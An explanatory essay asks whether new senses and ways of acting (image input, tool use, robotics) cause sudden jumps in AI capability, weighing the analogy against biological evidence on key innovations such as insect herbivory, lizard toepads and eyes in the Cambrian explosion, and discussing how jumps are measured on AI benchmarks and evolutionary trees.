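# Do new senses and new ways of acting cause sudden jumps in AI capability?

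## What counts as a new modality, and what counts as a jump?

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets them answer questions, translate and write software. The first ones took in and produced only text. Many current models also accept images, and some accept speech. With suitable software around them, they can run code, search the web, use a mouse and keyboard or steer a robot arm. Some forecasters expect such additions to cause sudden jumps in AI capability, because eyes and wings supposedly caused similar jumps in what animals could do.

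Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A new sense or a new limb opened ways of life that an animal's ancestors could not take up.
2. Rapid expansion followed, in the number of species and the variety of their forms.
3. AI systems are now gaining senses and limbs.
4. So AI will expand rapidly too.

The third step is easy to support. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that its newest models improved in vision and, during testing, "made substantial progress on robotics evaluations". The first two steps come from biology, where such a trait is called a key innovation and the second step is disputed. The conclusion is difficult to apply to AI because AI systems don't expand by splitting into more species, as groups of animals do. Some measure of capability has to replace the number of species, and whether AI has "jumped"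 depends a good deal on which measure one picks.

### Senses and limbs for a language model

A modality is a kind of input that a system can receive (a perceptual modality) or a kind of action that it can take (an action modality). Among perceptual modalities, image input lets a model find the total on a photographed receipt, and speech input lets it follow a spoken instruction without a transcript. Among action modalities, code execution lets a model write a short program, run it, and use the result. Mouse control lets it click through a web form, and a robot arm lets it lift a cup. Tool use is the usual term for calling outside software, such as a code interpreter or a search engine, and reading what it returns.

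Much of an action modality lies outside the model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile of one of Anthropic's November 2026 models, lists text and images as its inputs and text as its only output. A model like that can still run programs, because other software reads its text and carries out the commands in it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, calls this software a scaffold, which gives the model tools and manages the back-and-forth. So a model can gain a new way of acting without changing, if somebody writes a better scaffold. It can also gain one through months of training in how to use it. In both cases, the score that testers record afterwards measures the model and scaffold together.

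A modality can also be new to one system when other systems have long had it. For example, programs could turn speech into text long before any language model accepted speech as input.

### Four things that "jump" can mean

Researchers compare systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. It tends to rise whether or not anyone adds a modality, partly because developers find better methods and partly because they use more training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training a model. So when a model with a new modality beats older models, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from the modality.

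A hypothetical language model handles only text. For years, its testers have given each version a science exam full of diagrams, replacing each diagram with a written description. Scores have risen by 5 points a year, and last year's version scored 50. If the developer now adds image input, four things could happen.

An access gain makes it possible to attempt tasks that require the modality. The new version can read photographed receipts, which no earlier version could attempt, though it may read them badly. It may still score 55 on the science exam, exactly as the trend predicted, do no better on written questions, and improve no faster in later years.

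A jump above trend is a score well above what earlier progress predicted for that date. Say the new version sees the diagrams themselves and scores 70. There is no access gain on this exam, because the earlier versions took it too. The next version might add only the usual 5 points, and seeing diagrams might not help on tests without them.

A change of pace is a lasting change in how fast scores rise. In this example, the new version scores an unremarkable 55, but the developer can now train its successors on millions of diagrams, and they score 65, 75 and 85. On a graph, the line gets steeper without a step.

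Spillover is improvement on tasks that do not need the new modality. Suppose training on captioned photographs makes the model slightly better at written questions about which objects fit inside which, even though its image input works too poorly to be useful. The gain might be a point or two, well within the trend, and might never recur.

Several of these can arrive together, which is probably why the word "jump" covers all four. But the argument from evolution relies on some more than others. "Rapid expansion" most naturally means a change of pace, or at least a jump above trend. The larger hope that sight or a body would make AI more capable in general depends on spillover. An access gain alone supports neither the claim of rapid expansion nor the hope of general improvement.

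This kind of jump is also almost guaranteed, because a model that gains the ability to accept images can, by definition, attempt tasks it could not attempt before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran into the same problem with technology in general. Its page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across the board) gives the example of the number of scooters of one particular brand, which went from zero to one on the first day of production. Measured in years of earlier progress, that jump was infinitely large, and every new product makes one like it. AI Impacts treats such cases separately.

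AI Impacts does not worry much about such first steps because an important one should show up in some broader measure that people were already tracking. This seems right for most modalities. When a language model first accepts speech, its own transcription score rises from zero, but the best score achieved by any transcription software may not change. If speech input transformed what computers can do, the broader score should rise too. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures, so the test is not conclusive. An access gain can also be worth a lot of money, but it is evidence of a sudden jump only if a measure that was already rising starts to rise differently.

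### Counting a jump in years of progress

For things that were already rising, AI Impacts has a simple measure, which it sets out in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It expresses a jump as the number of extra years that the old trend would have needed to get to the same place:

years ahead of trend = (observed score − score predicted by the trend) ÷ past progress per year

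In the invented science exam, the trend predicted a score of 55, and the version that could see the diagrams scored 70. Past progress was 5 points a year, so the 15-point excess puts the model three years ahead of trend. AI Impacts gives an example of a larger jump. A quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now stands at 800. The trend predicted 610, so the excess of 190 units equals 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

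The prediction starts from the last record and keeps growing through any years without a new one. If a century passes without progress and then a century's worth comes at once, the formula gives a jump of zero. If past progress was zero, the formula has no rate to divide by, as in the scooter example.

AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships and cotton gins but are far too coarse for AI benchmarks. Many benchmarks go from too hard to too easy within a few years, so months are a more useful unit for measuring jumps on them.

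The arithmetic is simple, but choosing what to measure and which trend to compare it with takes judgement, and either choice can completely change the answer.

The choice of measure first. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability that it builds from many benchmarks. Its *Methodology* links a model's place on the scale to its expected score on any one benchmark:

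expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that says how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in capability looks more than twice as large on a graph of ARC-AGI scores.

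The problem is worse at the bottom of the scale. Suppose capability rises steadily by 5 index points a year, from 125 to 140. By Epoch's formula, the yearly scores on ARC-AGI would be roughly 1%, 4%, 10% and 25%. Someone who drew a straight line through the first three scores would predict about 15% for the last year and conclude that the model was more than two years ahead of trend. If they instead assumed that scores multiply by a constant factor each year, they would predict about 30% and conclude that the same model was slightly below trend. Neither method would show that capability had risen at a constant rate. For this reason alone, a leap on one benchmark just after a model gains a sense is weak evidence of a jump in capability.

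The shape of the trend matters just as much when the numbers grow by doubling. For example, the longest task the best model can handle might go from 1 hour to 2 to 4 in successive years, and then to 16 the next year. With a straight-line trend of 1.5 hours a year, the prediction is 5.5 hours, and the new model is seven years ahead. With an exponential trend that doubles every year, the prediction is 8 hours, and the model is one year ahead. AI Impacts leaves the choice of curve to the researcher's judgement but leans towards exponential curves when in doubt, which usually makes jumps smaller.

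Whether an advance counts as a jump also depends on where the trend begins and ends. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the history of land speed records when it treated all the records as one straight line. When it split them into several lines, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years.

### Two measures that run for years

Single benchmarks quickly stop being useful for tracking progress, so most claims about the overall course of AI rest on two longer series, the ECI and METR's time horizon. The ECI now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, expressed as the time those tasks take people. A two-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*,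 the paper that introduced the measure, found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

Even with a longer series, whether a model counts as a jump can depend on the choice of trend line. Epoch AI draws two lines through the frontier of its index. One rises by 6 points a year and covers ordinary models from March 2023 to February 2025. The other rises by 14 points a year and covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from September 2024 on. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, scored 142.7. The older line was at about 134.3 on that date, which puts o1 some sixteen months ahead of trend and outside the 90% prediction range for the next model. The newer line was at about 141, which puts o1 roughly six weeks ahead and well inside the range. But nobody could have drawn the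 newer line in December 2024, because o1 is one of the first points on it. Until more models arrive, a jump above trend looks the same as the start of a faster trend, so AI Impacts uses a rule of thumb of waiting for the third point before accepting that a faster trend has begun.

Equal steps on a chart may also represent unequal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a more flexible model of how a task's difficulty depends on its length. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart.

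The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the estimate for any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons under several assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons rose by 28–47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts. By May 2026 METR was also warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long, and its November 2026 update added far longer ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported.

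Each series can miss or obscure the effect of a new modality. Epoch fits its index to whatever scores a model has, so a text-only model need not lose points for image tasks it cannot attempt, and an access gain may barely change the index. The index also combines benchmarks that require sight or computer control with many that are pure text, so a rise in the total could come from either. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model that gained image input would improve on these mainly through spillover, while one that gained the ability to run code would benefit directly.

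## What is a key innovation, and how do biologists test for one?

The argument from evolution has two biological steps: a new trait opened new ways of life, and rapid expansion followed. Some biologists use the term "key innovation" for any new trait that lets organisms use their environment in a new way. Others use it only for traits that make a group gain species faster. Under the narrower usage, "key innovations cause rapid expansion" is true by definition and gives a forecaster no information about eyes or wings. Under the broader usage, biologists still have to check whether expansion followed.

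### From ways of life to rates of increase

The concept of a key innovation draws on the idea of adaptive zones, which the American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson developed in the 1940s. A niche is one species' way of life. In this tradition, *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* defines an adaptive zone as a set of related niches that a lineage occupies thanks to a new trait. Living in trees is a zone, and catching moths on tree trunks at night is one of its niches. Simpson held that rapid diversification follows entry into a new zone. Mitter, Farrell and Wiegmann (1988) observed in *The phylogenetic study of adaptive zones* that people often invoked this idea after the fact, to explain groups that already stood out for their diversity.

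Alden Miller introduced the term key innovation in 1949. According to Biswas, Ghosh and Agashe (2025), in *In 'hot' pursuit*, he meant a new trait, of body or behaviour, that let animals exploit niches they could not reach before. His definition did not consider the number of species. Biologists began to define key innovations by diversification rate as they acquired better evolutionary trees and statistical methods. Givnish (2015) traces this later definition to Slowinski and Guyer in 1993, and it is still in use. *Key Adaptive Trait Promotes Contrasting Modes of Diversification in a Bivalve Clade*, a study from 2024, counts a trait as key if it raises diversification "regardless of whether or not an ecological shift occurs".

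The two definitions match two meanings of "jump" in AI. A trait that opens a new way of life corresponds to an access gain, and a trait that raises the diversification rate corresponds to a change of pace. Biologists have a similar problem with the word "success". Hunter (1998), in *Key innovations and the ecology of macroevolution*, pointed out that a group's "success" can mean many species, long-lasting species or a wide variety of forms.

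In 1995 Stephen Heard and David Hauser sorted the proposed ways a trait could raise the rate into three classes. The trait may let a lineage into a new adaptive zone. It may raise the fitness of its bearers so much that they replace another group. Or it may make lineages more likely to specialise in what they eat or how they reproduce, so that species split more readily. The nectar spurs of columbine flowers are a likely example of the third. Only pollinators with long enough tongues can reach the nectar in a long spur, so a change in spur length can stop two populations from exchanging pollen.

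These mechanisms should leave different patterns. Replacement can leave the total number of species roughly unchanged, and lineages can split more easily without taking up a new way of life. A higher diversification rate alone is therefore poor evidence that a new zone opened. Heard and Hauser wanted evidence of the ecological mechanism as well as a statistical comparison between groups, and they found that few of the hypotheses proposed at the time had either.

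### Two equally old groups

The net diversification rate is the speciation rate minus the extinction rate. A group with a negative rate is losing species. As *Radiating pain* explains, the number of living species in a group depends on both this rate and the group's age, since an older group has had longer to accumulate species. Comparing groups of the same age removes the effect of age.

Take two invented groups of beetles that split from a common ancestor 50 million years ago. One now has 1,000 species and the other 100. Rabosky and Benson (2021), in *Ecological and biogeographic drivers of biodiversity cannot be resolved using clade age-richness*, give the usual formula for estimating the net rate from a group's age and its number of species:

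r = ln[n(1 − ε) + ε] ÷ t

Here n is the number of living species, t is the group's age, and ε is the extinction rate divided by the speciation rate, which the researcher has to assume. With no extinction (ε = 0), the larger group has a net rate of 0.138 new species per existing species per million years, and the smaller group has 0.092. If nine species died out for every ten that arose (ε = 0.9), the rates would be about 0.092 and 0.048. Because growth compounds, a rate only 1.5 to 1.9 times as high gives the larger group ten times as many species after 50 million years. A steady, modest advantage can therefore look like a sudden burst to someone who sees only the final species counts.

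### The test on plant-eating insects

A single pair of groups proves little, since one of them was bound to end up larger. Mitter and his co-authors turned the comparison into a proper test by repeating it. They chose plant-eating in insects because it is a zone that biologists can define without reference to any particular group, and because many lineages have entered it independently. A sister-clade comparison of this kind has four steps:

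1. On an evolutionary tree, find two groups that are each other's closest relatives. They split from one ancestor, so they are equally old.
2. Check that they differ in the trait. Here, one group eats plants and the other does not, or does so much less.
3. Count the living species in each and record which group has more.
4. Repeat with other, separate pairs, and work out how often chance alone would favour the trait so consistently.

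If plant-eating made no difference, the plant-eaters would be expected to have more species in about half the pairs. In the 1988 study, they had more species in 11 of 13 pairs. Chance alone would put them ahead in at least 11 pairs only about 1% of the time.

Wiens, Lapoint and Whiteman (2015), in *Herbivory increases diversification across insect clades*, repeated the exercise at the level of whole orders, the large divisions of the insects such as beetles and flies. They found five pairs of sister orders that differ in their share of plant-eating species:

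- stick insects and webspinners
- moths (with butterflies) and caddisflies
- flies and fleas
- true bugs and thrips
- beetles and twisted-wing parasites

In all five pairs, the more herbivorous order has more species. If each pair's result were as random as a coin toss, the chance of all five going this way would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 0.031.

That passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but only because the test is one-tailed, so it counts only results in favour of plant-eating. If five out of five in the other direction would have been just as striking, the test should be two-tailed, which doubles the figure to about 0.063. Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) note in *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* that a two-tailed test needs at least six pairs to reach significance.

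The pairs also differ in more than diet. Fleas, for example, are wingless bloodsuckers, so the contrast with flies could be due as much to wings or parasitism as to eating plants. Repetition helps, because an accidental difference is unlikely to favour the same side every time, but five repetitions are not many.

Wiens and colleagues did not rest their case on the five pairs alone. They also compared the estimated net rates of 31 orders with the share of plant-eating species in each, allowing for how closely related the orders are. Plant-eating explained roughly 25–35% of the variation in rates. Within five large orders, however, the results were mixed:

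| Order | Pairs in which the more herbivorous group has more species | Variation in rates that plant-eating explains |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 13 of 19 as printed, probably 16 of 19 | about 12–14% |
| Beetles | 13 of 21 | no significant relationship |
| True bugs | 2 of 4 | about 9% |
| Wasps, bees and ants | 0 of 4 | no significant relationship |
| Grasshoppers and crickets | 2 of 3 | no significant relationship |

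The printed count for flies, 13 out of 19, looks like a mistake for 16. Wiens and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0022, which is the probability of getting 16 or more heads in 19 coin tosses. The probability of 13 or more is about 0.08. A count of 16 also reproduces the p-value of 0.0135 that they report for all 53 non-overlapping pairs together, so the case for flies seems sound.

Beetles fit the hypothesis less well. They have over 380,000 described species, more than any other order, and they account for one of the five comparisons between orders that support it. But Wiens and colleagues found no link between plant-eating and diversification rate across 321 groups of beetles. Plant-eating may therefore not be why beetles are so much more diverse than their parasitic sister order.

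Even where the link holds, the mechanism can't be determined from the counts. Wiens and colleagues suggest two possibilities. Plants are an enormous food supply that few insect orders use, so feeding on them may have opened a new adaptive zone. Plants are also very varied and well defended, so each insect species tends to feed on only a few of them, which may have made it easier for species to split. *Diversification of carnivorous parasitic insects* (Wiegmann, Mitter and Farrell, 1993) had already set out much the same alternatives for the 1988 result. Only the new adaptive zone fits the idea of a trait that opens up many unused opportunities.

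### More species without a faster rate

Daniel Rabosky, one of the biologists behind several of these statistical critiques, argued in 2017 that the diversification rate is the wrong test for a key innovation. He reasoned from Simpson's zones that a lineage entering a new zone begins to fill it, but the relatives it left behind have their own zone to fill. The theory implies that the parent group, which includes both lineages, ends up with more species than it would have had in one zone, but not that the new zone fills faster.

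Suppose, for example, that the ground has room for only 100 species in a group of lizards. One lineage evolves a better grip and produces 80 species in the trees, while the ground-dwellers still reach 100. The grip has raised the group's total from 100 species to 180. But a sister-clade comparison would count this pair as evidence against the grip being a key innovation, because the two branches are equally old and the ground-dwellers have more species.

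Givnish likewise argues that some traits and new zones lower the diversification rate but still add to overall diversity. Wainwright and Price (2016) point out that even a large improvement in performance may lead only to specialisation on one resource, without further ecological diversification.

Rabosky's definition is probably closer to what Simpson's theory predicts, but it is much harder to test with counts. Biologists can count the species in a living sister group, but they can't observe how many species the lizards would have had without the grip. Instead of counting species, he suggests using evolutionary trees to look for major shifts in ecology and body form.

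Newer work similarly leaves the number of species out of the definition. Aryeh Miller, who reviewed the subject with James Stroud and Jonathan Losos in 2023, defines key innovations as new features that make major ecological shifts possible. In an earlier study, he and Stroud applied this idea to the sticky toepads of lizards, using an evolutionary tree of 2,692 species. They inferred that lizards had moved into the trees more than 100 separate times, in many cases without toepads, so toepads are clearly not required. But lineages with toepads rarely lost them and tended to stay in the trees, while lineages without them left at a higher rate. Ground-dwelling lizards that already had toepads also moved into the trees at a high rate. Miller takes this as evidence that toepads may be a key to life in the trees.

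The evidence for toepads is weaker under the rate definition. Garcia-Porta and Ord (2013) studied a large group of Australasian geckos and found no evidence that toepads had significantly increased diversification. The two studies do not contradict each other, because this one measured the growth of a group and the other measured access to a way of life.

Biswas and colleagues found the same split for a new sense: many boas and pythons have pits along their lips that detect the heat of other animals. The pits evolved at least five times, and snakes with them are more likely to live in trees and eat warm-blooded prey. Lineages with pits had a net diversification rate of about 0.14, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 for those without, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evolutionary tree included 92 species, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Biswas and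 colleagues still call the pits a key innovation, on ecological grounds.

### Why rates are hard to read from a tree

A sister-clade comparison uses very little of the information in a tree. Since 2007 many biologists have used models that include all the branches, beginning with BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction). They fit one version in which species with and without a trait have different speciation rates, and another in which the rates are equal. If the version with two rates fits much better, they conclude that the trait is associated with faster or slower speciation.

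Rabosky and Goldberg showed how easily BiSSE can find a link where none exists. It linked small bodies to faster speciation on a tree of 87 whale species (dolphins included), with a p-value of 0.02. They then simulated 400 sets of traits on the same tree, none of which had any effect on speciation. BiSSE wrongly flagged more than 77% of them, compared with the roughly 5% expected from a sound test. The error rate was the expected 5% on simulated trees in which every lineage speciated at the same rate, so something about the real tree caused the extra errors.

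They also tested a trait that could not affect speciation, the length of each species' Latin name. They looked at birds, fishes, amphibians, and lizards and snakes. In each group, more than 69% of the trees showed a significant link between name length and speciation, including 60 of the 61 trees for fishes.

Part of the explanation is that dolphins diversified unusually fast for reasons unrelated to the trait under study. The basic model can attribute that difference only to the trait, so a trait that happens to be more common in dolphins looks like the cause. This can't explain everything, because when Rabosky and Goldberg shuffled traits at random among the whales, all 1,000 shuffles still gave a statistically significant result, and they have no full explanation for it.

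Later models include hidden traits, which stand in for unmeasured causes. Biswas and colleagues used such a model for their snakes, and the best version explained the differences in diversification by a hidden factor, not the pits. In Rabosky and Goldberg's preliminary tests, adding a hidden trait reduced false positives on simulated trees but not enough on real ones. They think looking for the same effect in many separate groups is more dependable.

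Many famous innovations lack replication, a problem that Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn highlighted in a 2015 paper. If a thousand species inherited a trait from one ancestor, the trait still arose only once. Anything else that the ancestor acquired at about the same time, or any new continent that its descendants reached, fits the data equally well. A method that treats the thousand species as separate evidence will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. In a sister-clade comparison, a trait that arose once gives only one pair, and one pair, like one coin toss, can never give a p-value below 0.5. The heat-sensing pits of pit vipers, which sit between the eye and the nostril, evolved only once, so Biswas and colleagues decline to extend their verdict on boas and pythons to these snakes.

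Estimates from age and species number have a different weakness. Rabosky and Benson proved that biologists cannot use these two figures alone to tell whether a group had a positive net rate or its speciation and extinction exactly balanced. The balanced history can be far-fetched, and Rabosky and Benson do not propose it as a good explanation. In the invented group of 1,000 beetle species, it would mean that each species lasted only about 50,000 years on average.

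Their fossil evidence is more damaging. They computed the rate for 15 groups as it would have been measured at different times in the past, and found that it fell more than tenfold, on average, between the earliest and latest dates. An observer in the Early Cretaceous, more than 100 million years ago, would have predicted between 12 million and 110 million species of marine snails and their relatives today, but there are about 37,000.

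Wiens and colleagues used an estimator of this type to compare 31 orders. They report that their conclusions hold when they use plain species numbers instead, and the sister-pair comparisons don't need the estimator. The evidence therefore still supports an overall link between plant-eating and diversity, but the exact rates are not very reliable.

The hardest limit concerns timing. Biologists can try to estimate how rates of speciation and extinction changed over time from a tree that shows when living species split from one another. If both rates stayed constant, the tree is in theory enough to estimate each of them. But Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell showed in 2020 that if the rates can vary over time, infinitely many histories of speciation and extinction fit any such tree equally well.

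Those histories can differ widely. In one, for example, each species splits at a rate of 0.2 per million years and dies out at a rate of 0.1, and both rates stay constant. In another, no species ever dies out, and the splitting rate doubles from 0.1 in the distant past to 0.2 today. Any given tree of living species is as probable under one history as under the other. With steady extinction, many recently formed species have not yet had time to die out, so the tree has a surplus of young branches, just as it would if splitting had recently sped up.

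This problem matters more than the false positives for the argument about sudden jumps. A sister-clade comparison avoids it, since the comparison needs only the final count and the fact that the groups are equally old. But with only that information, it can't show whether the lead came in a burst just after the new trait appeared or built up slowly over the whole period. To tell these apart, biologists need fossils or a further assumption about how rates behave.

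### The case for keeping the simple definition

Despite these objections, some biologists still define a key innovation by its effect on diversification. Blaimer, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, acknowledge the criticism that one trait rarely explains a group's success, but they see an appeal in the definition's "simplicity with regard to hypothesis testing". They urge caution about traits that evolved only once and about rates inferred from dated trees. They tested four candidate innovations in Hymenoptera, the order of wasps, bees, ants and sawflies, using a tree of 765 specimens from 94 families.

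One candidate was the parasitoid way of life, in which a larva completes its development by feeding on a single host. About 70% of described species in the order live this way, and it was plainly a new way to live. But Blaimer and colleagues found no immediate rise in the diversification rate after parasitoids first appeared, more than 230 million years ago. They did find a major effect when some descendants of parasitoids went back to feeding on plants, as bees did with pollen and gall wasps did with plant galls. The evidence for the narrow wasp waist and the stinger was ambiguous.

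These results disagree with the herbivory test, in which none of the four pairs from this order favoured the plant-eaters. Wiens and colleagues classed only about 7% of the order as plant-eating, so they must have left out most or all of the bees, which make up more than a tenth of its described species. Blaimer and colleagues counted pollen-feeding and separated it from the older leaf- and wood-eating habits of sawflies. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about what counts as eating plants.

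Their rates are uncertain, as is usual for such estimates. The best arrangement of rate changes on their main tree had a probability of only 0.019, although the next-best arrangements were very similar. Still, the parasitoids are a good argument for the simple definition. They would have met the ecological definition as soon as they found a new way to live, but the rate definition also required faster growth, which was absent at first.

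## Did eyes, wings and other new organs set off bursts of new species?

Eyes are the most famous case of a new sense that supposedly changed evolution. The zoologist Andrew Parker argues that the first eye able to form an image triggered the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared relatively rapidly in the fossil record, starting about 540 million years ago. If he is right, one new sense transformed almost the whole animal kingdom, including lineages that never acquired it. That effect would be far larger than the lead that plant-eating insects have over their sister groups.

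### The light switch theory

As Parker tells it in the newspaper article *You can see it in their eyes*, animals had been soft-bodied, like worms, for 300 million years. Some could sense light, but none could form an image. Then a trilobite, a distant relative of spiders and shrimps, evolved eyes that could. It also evolved swimming and strong, grasping limbs, and became the first active predator to hunt by sight. Its prey adapted with shells, spines, warning colours and faster swimming. In less than five million years, nearly all the major animal groups had evolved hard parts.

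The theory is attractive because it explains why many unrelated groups evolved armour at about the same time. It also predicts that eyes came first and armour soon after, which can be checked against fossils. Parker dates the first eyes to about 530 million years ago. He dates the Chengjiang fossils of southwest China, a rich collection of spiny and armoured animals, to 525 million years ago, only about five million years later.

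The order now looks wrong, because armour was common for up to 20 million years before the first known trilobite. Ariel Chipman's *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity* (2026) dates the first trilobites to 521 million years ago, and *Points of view in understanding trilobite eyes* dates the earliest trilobite with preserved units of a compound eye to about 520 million years ago. *Centimeter-wide worm-like fossils from the lowest Cambrian of South China* describes tubes, shells and small armour plates as the characteristic fossils of the period from about 541 to 521 million years ago.

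Parker answers that the earliest "shells" came from soft-bodied animals whose remains hardened after death. Chipman describes a much wider range of remains, including defensive spines, claws and feeding organs, and says that palaeontologists usually read their growing abundance as a sign of an arms race between predators and prey. Unusual preservation might account for a few of these fossils, but it is not a convincing explanation for all of them.

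The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris made the same complaint about timing when he reviewed Parker's book for American Scientist (2003). He wrote that the explosion was, if anything, subsiding by the time trilobites evolved. He accepted that eyes were probably one factor, but called the idea that a single sighted trilobite started the explosion "hopelessly simplistic".

Fossils from Yunnan move the start of the explosion back further. The University of Oxford's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals* (2026) reports more than 700 specimens between 554 and 539 million years old. They include worm-like animals with complex feeding structures and relatives of starfish. Palaeontologists had known such animals mostly from the Cambrian. The team thinks similar animals are missing from other sites of that age because the rocks rarely preserve soft tissue. Early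 eyes could be missing for the same reason, so the oldest fossil eye is a poor guide to when eyes first evolved.

### Could eyes be older than their fossils?

Parker's order might still be right if soft-bodied animals had eyes long before trilobites did. There is some evidence for this. *Reassessing a cryptic history of early trilobite evolution* discusses tracks of arthropods (animals with jointed legs, such as insects, spiders, crabs and trilobites) that are 10 to 15 million years older than the first trilobites. The animals that made these tracks may have been able to see.

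Genes offer another way to date vision. In *Molecular palaeontology illuminates the evolution of ecdysozoan vision*, Fleming, Kristensen and colleagues (2018) built a family tree of the genes for opsins, the proteins that let animals detect light, from living arthropods and their relatives. They used the differences between the genes to estimate when each gene duplicated. Three duplications took the ancestors of modern arthropods from one visual opsin to four. An animal needs at least two kinds of visual pigment to tell colours apart. The estimated dates of the duplications fall between 615 and 558 million years ago, before the Cambrian, and the three duplications took between 35 and 71 million years.

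Eyes seem to have grown more complex along with the genes. *Pambdelurion*, a 518-million-year-old relative of the arthropods, had simple reflective eye patches and probably one opsin gene. *Opabinia*, which had five compound eyes, probably inherited two opsin genes. The common ancestor of living arthropods had four. Dates from this kind of molecular clock are uncertain, and having opsins is not the same as having eyes. *On the origins of arrestin and rhodopsin* points out that jellyfish and their relatives have opsins too. But the evidence suggests that eyes improved gradually over tens of millions of years.

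This is a problem for the light switch theory. The trilobites' eyes came too late to be the trigger. Much earlier eyes may have appeared before the Cambrian radiation, as the theory requires, but vision probably did not arise at a single moment. Fleming and colleagues still think vision probably helped to shape the radiation, and their dates do not rule that out. But the dates weaken the claim that vision set it off suddenly, which is the claim a forecaster of sudden jumps would need.

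*The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* cites a point in Parker's favour, that image-forming eyes appeared at nearly the same time in many phyla (the largest divisions of the animal kingdom, such as the arthropods or the molluscs). The paper dates the evolution of the vertebrates' camera-like eye to between 560 and 520 million years ago. A sighted predator could have forced other groups to evolve eyes, as Parker's theory implies. But something else could equally have changed and made eyes worth having in all of these groups at once.

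### Oxygen, genes and brains

*The Cosmic Zoo*, a paper on how likely complex life is to evolve, sorts the many candidates for that something else into two classes. In one, changes in the physical world, particularly rising oxygen, allowed large and energetic animals to exist. In the other, animals acquired the genes needed to build complicated bodies. Holland (2015), in *Did homeobox gene duplications contribute to the Cambrian explosion?*, describes a review that favours a cascade of causes over any single one. In that account, rising seas created shallow habitats, erosion released calcium and phosphate into the water, and animals used the calcium to make skeletons. Holland adds that none of this could have produced such variety without suitable genes.

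Chipman also prefers a cascade. In his account, worm-like animals were grazing on mats of bacteria on the sea floor by about 550 million years ago. About 539 million years ago, animals began to burrow through the mats and destroy them. Predation soon became widespread, and food webs gained more levels. These early changes affected almost all animals with matching left and right sides.

He then turns to a later change that affected only a few phyla. Arthropods, molluscs and annelids (the phylum of earthworms) became much more complex than the rest, at different times during the Cambrian. His explanation, the brain-first hypothesis, runs roughly as follows:

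1. A crowded environment, full of predators and prey, produced more signals for an animal to notice and act on.
2. Natural selection favoured better sense organs and, more importantly, larger brains with specialised regions.
3. Building such a brain required more elaborate genetic controls, to switch genes on and off in the right places.
4. Evolution reused those controls to build other specialised organs, such as a gut with distinct regions.
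5. Animals with more specialised organs could take up more ways of life, and their groups gained species.

In Chipman's account, senses play an important part but do not start the process. They improve because the environment has already become more complicated, and they increase the number of species only indirectly, through changes to the brain and then the rest of the body. Chipman says earlier proposals that better senses drove the explosion have "not gained traction". He thinks the process was a gradual feedback loop.

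The brain-first hypothesis is untested. It predicts that the gene networks that build the brain should have the largest range of controls in all three phyla, and that other organs should use only parts of that set, with different parts in different phyla. If each organ has its own separate controls, that would count against the hypothesis. Chipman also cannot firmly explain why other phyla in the same seas did not evolve this way. Complexity is not the only route to diversity, since he counts the nematodes, a phylum of simple worms, as arguably the richest in species.

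The Cambrian explosion happened only once, and too many things changed together to isolate the effect of eyes. Traits that evolved only once present the same problem. Better evidence about eyes has to come from comparisons that biologists can repeat.

### What 17,000 fossil genera show about eyes

The largest such comparison is *Vision and the diversification of Phanerozoic marine invertebrates* (Aberhan, Nürnberg and Kiessling, 2012). It used fossil records of more than 17,000 genera (groups of closely related species) of marine invertebrates from roughly the last 540 million years, and compared how genera with and without sight had fared. All the animals lived on or above the sea floor in shallow water. This matters because animals buried in mud or living in the dark depths have little use for eyes, and might differ from sighted animals for many other reasons.

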